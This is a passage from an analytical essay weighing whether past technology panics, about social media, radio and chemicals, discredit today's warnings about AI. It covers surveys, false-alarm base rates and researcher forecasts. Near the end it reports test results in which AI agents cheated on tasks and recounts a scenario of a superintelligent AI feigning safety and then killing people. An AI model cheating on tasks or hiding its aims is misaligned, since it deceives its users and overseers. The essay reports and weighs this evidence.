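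Orben made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*. She said the results were associations, not definite evidence of harm, but that they strengthened the case for protecting children online. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, agreed that the study didn't prove causation, but he thought the effects were small enough to be noise and that restrictions might do more harm than good.

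The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch think there is already a strong case that social media harms adolescents. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), they offer seven lines of evidence: surveys of young people, the testimony of parents, teachers and clinicians, internal company documents, and four kinds of academic study. They separate the question of whether the platforms are safe for children from the question of whether the platforms have damaged the mental health of whole populations.

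Their summary, After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, is strongest on safety. In Instagram's own research, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. Staff at Snap, the maker of Snapchat, wrote about receiving around 10,000 user reports of sexual blackmail each month. These are harms whether or not screen time correlates with depression. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming a young user. That case and others like it have brought out company documents that researchers had not seen, though the verdict itself isn't a scientific finding.

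The evidence on mental health across a population is weaker. Haidt and Rausch cite a meta-analysis of 32 experiments in which people who cut down on social media became less depressed and anxious. Most of these experiments lasted only a week or two, and the participants were young adults who knew they were cutting down. Haidt and Rausch reply that the short experiments may understate the benefit, since a teenager who quits alone still has friends who are online. That's possible, but the experiments can't show how much larger the benefit would be. Haidt and Rausch also cite studies showing that mental health worsened where fast broadband arrived, but broadband brought games, pornography and streaming along with social media.

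Orben has grown wary of treating experiments as conclusive. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, a 2025 paper she co-wrote with Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and others, notes that reviewers often prioritise randomised trials, which tend to find small or no effects, and then call concerns about social media overstated.

Even expert bodies have disagreed. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared American reports published between 2023 and 2024 by the Surgeon General's office, the American Psychological Association and the National Academies. The Surgeon General's office wanted tighter limits on children's access to social media, while the National Academies found that the research did not show social media changing adolescent health at the population level. The reports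 shared less than 1% of their sources, although largely the same literature was available to all of them. This is good evidence for Orben's claim that the field has no common foundation.

Her prediction that a new technology would draw the worry away has been less accurate. People still worry about social media, even though generative AI has been in the headlines since late 2022. Australia introduced its ban on social media accounts for under-16s in December 2025. The British government announced a similar ban in June 2026, with age limits for romantic chatbots in the same package, according to the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*. Governments are now acting on both technologies at once, and they are acting on social media before researchers have agreed.

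On this evidence, it is too early to blame social media for the general decline in teenagers' mental health, or to call concern about it a panic, as Anslow does when he criticises the campaigners who moved on to AI.

### Acting before the proof is in

Orben has since changed the emphasis of her theory. In her 2020 version, the main actors were worried parents, ambitious politicians and scientists without a theory. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, published in *Science*, Orben and Matias (2025) give technology companies a much larger part. They begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London coroner attributed her death to depression and the negative effects of online content, while scientists were still debating whether such content does harm.

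In the University of Cambridge's summary of the new cycle, companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to outside scientists, who lack money and access to the companies' data. The scientists can't produce strong causal evidence in time, so governments struggle to regulate, and the companies have even less reason to pay for research. J. Nathan Matias, who runs a research lab at Cornell, compared this with how oil and chemical firms had used the slowness of science to avoid responsibility.

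Their main proposal is "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold of evidence for starting to test a remedy. A science court, or a panel that includes the public and the people affected, would set the threshold. It would fall further if a company obstructed outside research and kept its own safety tests secret. Scientists would then try out safer designs while still investigating the harm, and these trials might reveal its cause.

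A low threshold is easier to defend for an experiment than for a ban, because a failed experiment can be stopped easily. Politicians could still conflate the two, and Anslow would have reason to object if they did.

Orben and Matias also want public registries where people can report harms, like those for polluted waterways and car crashes. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* argues that people feel ignored when experts tell them to wait for more evidence. Registries could reveal a new danger early, but they would measure its size poorly because news coverage would prompt more people to report.

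Przybylski and other researchers worry more about acting on bad evidence. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 prominent reviews of technology and young people's mental health and found that most of the underlying studies were correlational. They cite a South Korean law that barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 to 2021. Research suggested that the law had no effect. They fear that research on AI will repeat the mistakes of research on social media, and that in ten years "we could be back to square one".

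Their advice for studying AI is close to Orben's. Researchers shouldn't add up the hours a child spends with "AI", since homework help and a simulated romance have little in common. They should first ask children what they do with it, then measure particular uses, run randomised experiments where that is ethical, and obtain behavioural data from the companies. Two of the team, Przybylski and Matti Vuorre, declared that they were contributing to a research collaboration involving Meta. The article asks for this kind of access, but Orben and Matias worry about this kind of dependence on companies.

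The two proposals are less opposed than they look. A proper trial of South Korea's curfew might have exposed its failure long before 2021.

### Children and chatbots

Researchers know much more about how many children use chatbots than about how chatbots affect them. Australia's online safety regulator surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT and 8% had used an AI companion, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner. More than half of the users had turned to these tools for personal or social reasons, including advice about their health or feelings.

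One in five users reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction: 13% said the chatbot had tried to control them in some way, and 6% said it had given them harmful advice. Most children (85%) said a chatbot had made them feel something positive, and 47% said one had made them feel something negative. These percentages are rough because the children came from a commercial online panel and described their own experiences. The survey shows that potentially inappropriate or harmful interactions occur, but it did not follow the children to see whether they came to harm.

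In the United States, HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reported in June 2026 that 19.2% of adolescents used chatbots when they felt sad, nervous or stressed, and that most didn't tell their parents. Horváth's *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben* (2026), written for a Hungarian website, describes a Canadian study of nearly 40,000 pupils. More than a fifth had asked AI for emotional support or advice, and clinical-level emotional difficulties were twice as common among them as among non-users. The gap shrank but did not vanish when the researchers allowed for loneliness and other factors. They suspect that the children who turn to chatbots are already struggling.

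Preston's 1941 work on radio left the same puzzle, and researchers have few studies that could solve it. Teague and colleagues found too few long-term studies of chatbots to combine. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research on AI's mental effects as young and made up mostly of theoretical papers, one-off surveys and single-session experiments. The British plan concentrates on romantic chatbots. Madeline Reinecke, who studies the subject at Oxford with teenagers as co-researchers, says in the university's commentary that the teenagers consider romance an unlikely danger. They worry more about relying on AI for emotional support, trusting answers that merely sound expert, and losing skills through habitual use.

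## Whether past false alarms count against warnings about AI

Researchers have little direct evidence about many of the harms people expect from AI, so people may judge new warnings by how earlier ones turned out. Feifer did this when he wrote that technological fear-mongering has a poor track record. The reasoning is sound in principle. If nearly every fear of a new technology had proved wrong, the next one would probably be wrong too, unless people had a specific reason to think otherwise.

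But this reasoning needs a base rate, which here means the share of past warnings that proved right. To find it, someone would have to list the warnings from some period without regard to how they turned out, then count how many were right. Pessimists Archive can't supply that number because it collects fears that now look foolish. Another thousand clippings would confirm that false alarms are common, but wouldn't show that they outnumber the warnings that proved right.

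Even a complete list of past warnings would be little use for judging warnings of human extinction. Only living people can compile such a list, so no extinction warning on it can have come true. The list would look the same whether humanity had been safe all along or merely lucky.

### Studies that counted false alarms

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to a proper count. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, Mazur looked back after a generation at 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, and found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had drawn up the list in the 1970s, so Mazur couldn't choose cases to suit a conclusion.

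Mazur also looked for signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. They were also more often true when they appeared alone than when the news was already full of other scares. The amount of hype made no difference.

By these signs, warnings about AI are a mixed case. Many come from distinguished scientists, but they are often forecasts rather than research results, and they come amid many other alarms about technology. Mazur's rules also have exceptions. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT, wrote as a journalist and had no post at a research institution.

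Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, started with critics' complaints that precaution had led regulators to act on false alarms. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, found 88 alleged cases, and judged only four to be genuine false alarms. A case qualified only if regulators had acted against the supposed danger and scientists had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that it did not exist.

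Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later published a verdict on each case:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two dangers | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
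| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other genuine false alarms were about food irradiation, a feared return of swine flu in 1976, and a maize blight that led the American government to have farmers plant too much maize in 1971.

This result is awkward for critics of precaution, because they had put forward most of the cases. But it doesn't mean that only 4 in 88 alarms are false. The false fear that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism put many British parents off vaccination, but it isn't counted here because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. A newspaper archive of false alarms would certainly include it.

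The classification is also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had called risks "real" on weak grounds, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The two counts also differ on a scare over cranberries and weedkiller, which the review of Mazur's book describes as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner call the evidence unsettled.

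Two of Anslow's examples of harmful precaution are on the list. Hansen and Tickner put genetically modified organisms among the unsettled cases. They argue that economics did much to hold back nuclear power in the United States. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Public opposition also contributed, but Anslow's one-sentence account leaves out the economic causes.

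Hansen and Tickner's chapter appeared in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume collection mostly about warnings that governments ignored, such as those about lead in petrol. For the first volume, published in 2001, the editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. The collection is evidence that ignoring a warning can be disastrous. But it is a poor guide to how often warnings are right, because the editors chose cases in which they were, which is the opposite of the bias in Pessimists Archive.

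Most of these cases also differ from the media scares that Anslow and Orben describe because they concern chemicals, medicines, food and disease. Scientists can often measure exposure to such hazards and count the people who fall ill, and regulators usually had some laboratory or medical evidence before they acted. Parents who feared that radio was corrupting their children had no agreed measure of corruption. Fears of AI include both kinds. The risk that AI could help someone make a dangerous virus is close to an ordinary health hazard, while worry about children confiding in chatbots is more like the worry about radio. The risk of losing control of a highly capable machine doesn't closely resemble either.

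### Fears that came true

Whether a fear came true can also depend on who is judging. In *the doomers were right* (2025), the blogger algon33 argues that the alarmed people had a point in some of the usual examples of foolish alarm. Machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee shops helped revolutionaries to organise, and books made people value memory less. As with the Church's fear of printing, people who approve of the results today are judging by modern values. Someone who prized reciting epic poems from memory would see the effect of books on memory as a real loss.

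This is a good reason to be suspicious of lists of silly fears, though algon33 counts the doomsayers as right too easily. Those who said that coffee shops would destroy society were wrong if they meant it literally, and algon33 admits that the predictions were often exaggerated and that the benefits were larger than expected. algon33 also asserts, without giving evidence, that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

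The argument about values applies to some fears of AI. If people come to rely on machines for companionship or writing, their grandchildren may see nothing wrong with it and find today's critics as quaint as the defenders of memorised poetry. The argument doesn't apply to extinction, because there would be no later generation to get used to it.

### What a panic reveals about the danger

An example with invented numbers shows why a panic is weak evidence about whether a technology is harmful. Suppose people have feared 100 technologies, and 10 of them do grave harm. Suppose also that people react with something like panic to 80% of the harmful technologies and 90% of the harmless ones.

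| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Panic | 8 | 81 |
| No panic | 2 | 9 |

An observer should put the chance of grave harm at 10% before looking at the public reaction, and at 8 in 89, or about 9%, after seeing a panic. The panic barely changes the estimate because people panic about nearly everything. But someone who collected only the 81 false alarms might conclude that the danger was close to zero.

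Suppose researchers find evidence that is five times more likely to appear if the technology is harmful than if it is harmless. The odds of harm were 8 to 81. Multiplying by five makes them 40 to 81, which is a chance of 40 in 121, or about 33%. This assumes that the panic doesn't affect whether the evidence turns up. One decent piece of evidence about the technology therefore matters far more than the public panic.

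The historical base rate still affects this calculation. If half of all feared technologies did grave harm, the same evidence would raise the chance of grave harm above 80%. Anslow is right that a low base rate should make people demand more evidence, but nobody has measured the rate for technologies like AI. To treat panic itself as a sign of safety, he would need to show that people panic much less about harmful technologies than about harmless ones, and Mazur's finding about hype suggests that they don't.

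Whether a warning is worth acting on depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. In another example with invented numbers, a precaution would certainly prevent a harm that has a 9% chance of happening, but would itself do 1 unit of harm. If the harm it prevents is 20 units, the precaution saves 1.8 units on average and is worth taking. If that harm is 5 units, the precaution saves only 0.45 units on average and is not worth taking. A warning that is probably false can therefore still be worth acting on. But the harm done by a precaution has to include any benefits people give up, such as the cancer cure in Anslow's argument with Harris.

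The American government faced this kind of choice in 1976. A dozen soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a flu resembling the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped after about 40 million vaccinations because the vaccine might be linked to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

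Hansen and Tickner count this as a false alarm but doubt that it was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. One government adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought distributing it would then take too long. If they had been wrong about the delay, his plan would have provided most of the protection at less risk.

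### The case for scepticism

Some sceptics about AI catastrophe don't rely on a list of past mistakes. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a paper by Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) for the Abundance Institute, grants that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue calmly. It objects to people who inflate threats to frighten politicians into drastic action. It argues that this could lead to strict rules that prevent useful inventions, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from other risks.

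The paper lists several signs of a "technopanic", including quasi-religious language, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and failure to mention the drawbacks of those controls. Ignoring drawbacks is a fault in an argument. The other signs are weaker, since sweeping controls would be reasonable if the danger were great enough, and a warning that mentions a silly film can still be true. The paper is more persuasive about remedies. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, and it is fair to ask for very strong evidence before anyone adopts that policy.

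*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) likewise separates AI safety from AI doom. On that view, someone could support careful testing of AI and still think extinction far-fetched. Pinker criticizes "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to be safe, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

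Such a detailed story deserves some doubt, because every extra step makes it less likely. But the general warning would be right if any route led to disaster. Pinker also points out that 2027, which the forecasters had called their most likely year, was only about six weeks away. That date concerns how fast AI advances, and the killing comes three years later in the scenario. An uneventful 2027 would therefore damage the forecasters' reputation without settling whether advanced AI is dangerous.

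Twelve days before Pinker's essay appeared, the historian Rutger Bregman compared forecasters' records in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026). He reports that the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, and found all but one wrong. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks by themselves, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

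Bregman's comparison is a good answer to people who call AI a bubble or a con, but a poor one to Pinker or Anslow, who can accept that AI is powerful and still doubt that it will kill everyone. Bregman himself grants that the worried forecasters have been right about what AI can do, which is different from being right about what it will do to people. The comparison also relies on a small sample of two hand-picked forecasters.

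Still, Wiener's prediction was conditional on machines becoming much more capable. Now that they have, the sixty uneventful years are a weaker reason to dismiss old warnings like his.

### What AI researchers expect

Campaigners often appeal to the opinions of AI researchers. In 2023, Harris, Harari and a colleague asked readers of The New York Times to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. They based the comparison on a 2022 survey. Anslow objected in The Daily Beast that only 3% of the 4,271 researchers contacted, and 20% of those who took part, had answered the question.

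Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in *FAQ* (2025) that the number of respondents is small because her team gives most questions to a random fraction of the participants, which lets it ask more questions overall. Nearly everyone who sees a question answers it. In 2022, the team asked 162 people how likely it was that humans would fail to control advanced AI and so suffer extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%. Another 149 people answered a broader question about AI causing such an outcome, and their median was 5%. The campaigners had quoted the higher median, and Anslow had treated random selection as if most researchers had declined to reply.

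In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the questions with 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The medians were again 5% and 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Because the larger survey gave almost the same result, Anslow's complaint about the tiny sample no longer matters much.

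The answers are still guesses. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, although the invitation did not mention risk. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger but had a response rate of only 4%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the way the questions framed the risk. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

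Grace points out that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed worriers can't be producing the result. This answers the charge of bias well, but if people who have barely considered a question give the same number as everyone else, the number may not reflect much knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

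AI researchers have also been poor at predicting their own field. In 2023 they expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, as Bregman notes, OpenAI published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems. The surveys refute the claim that nobody who understands AI is worried about it, but they can't establish that the true risk is 5%. The plane comparison is misleading because engineers can test planes against a long record of flights and crashes.

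### Jobs, biological weapons and misbehaving agents

The fear that AI will take jobs is easier to test than some other fears about it. Total employment, which Anslow relies on, can hold steady while particular trades lose many jobs. A fairer test would compare changes in jobs and wages in the occupations where AI does the most work with those in similar occupations where it does very little.

Researchers' forecasts are little help here. In 2023, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. When asked which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics.

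AI has since advanced quickly in those fields. Bregman cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the company's AI led 1% of AI research tasks in March 2026 and 26% in August. This is evidence that AI can take over skilled work, but not that anyone has lost a job, because a company may use the time saved to do more research. Anslow could fairly say that earlier machines also took over tasks and left people with other work. Whether that continues depends on how many tasks people can still do better or more cheaply than AI.

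The evidence on biological weapons has changed as AI models have changed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence against the fear that AI will help people make biological weapons than old newspaper clippings are, though it covers only beginners using models from mid-2025.

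By September 2026, Anthropic was treating its Claude Opus 5.5 model as having reached its lower risk threshold, which covers help with existing chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds of such weapons. These are a developer's judgments about its own products, and a developer can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, without proof that it is. But they make it unsafe to rely on the earlier trial for reassurance about current models.

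Researchers can now also observe AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, doing things their users did not want. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Cheating on a task is far less serious than seizing power, but it is a modest, measurable version of the genie-like behavior that Wiener worried about in machines. The gap between models is partly encouraging because it suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable. Even the lowest rate, though, would mean about 8,000 cases in every million tasks if it carried over to ordinary use. Gray Swan's figures can't show whether a much more capable system would let people correct it.
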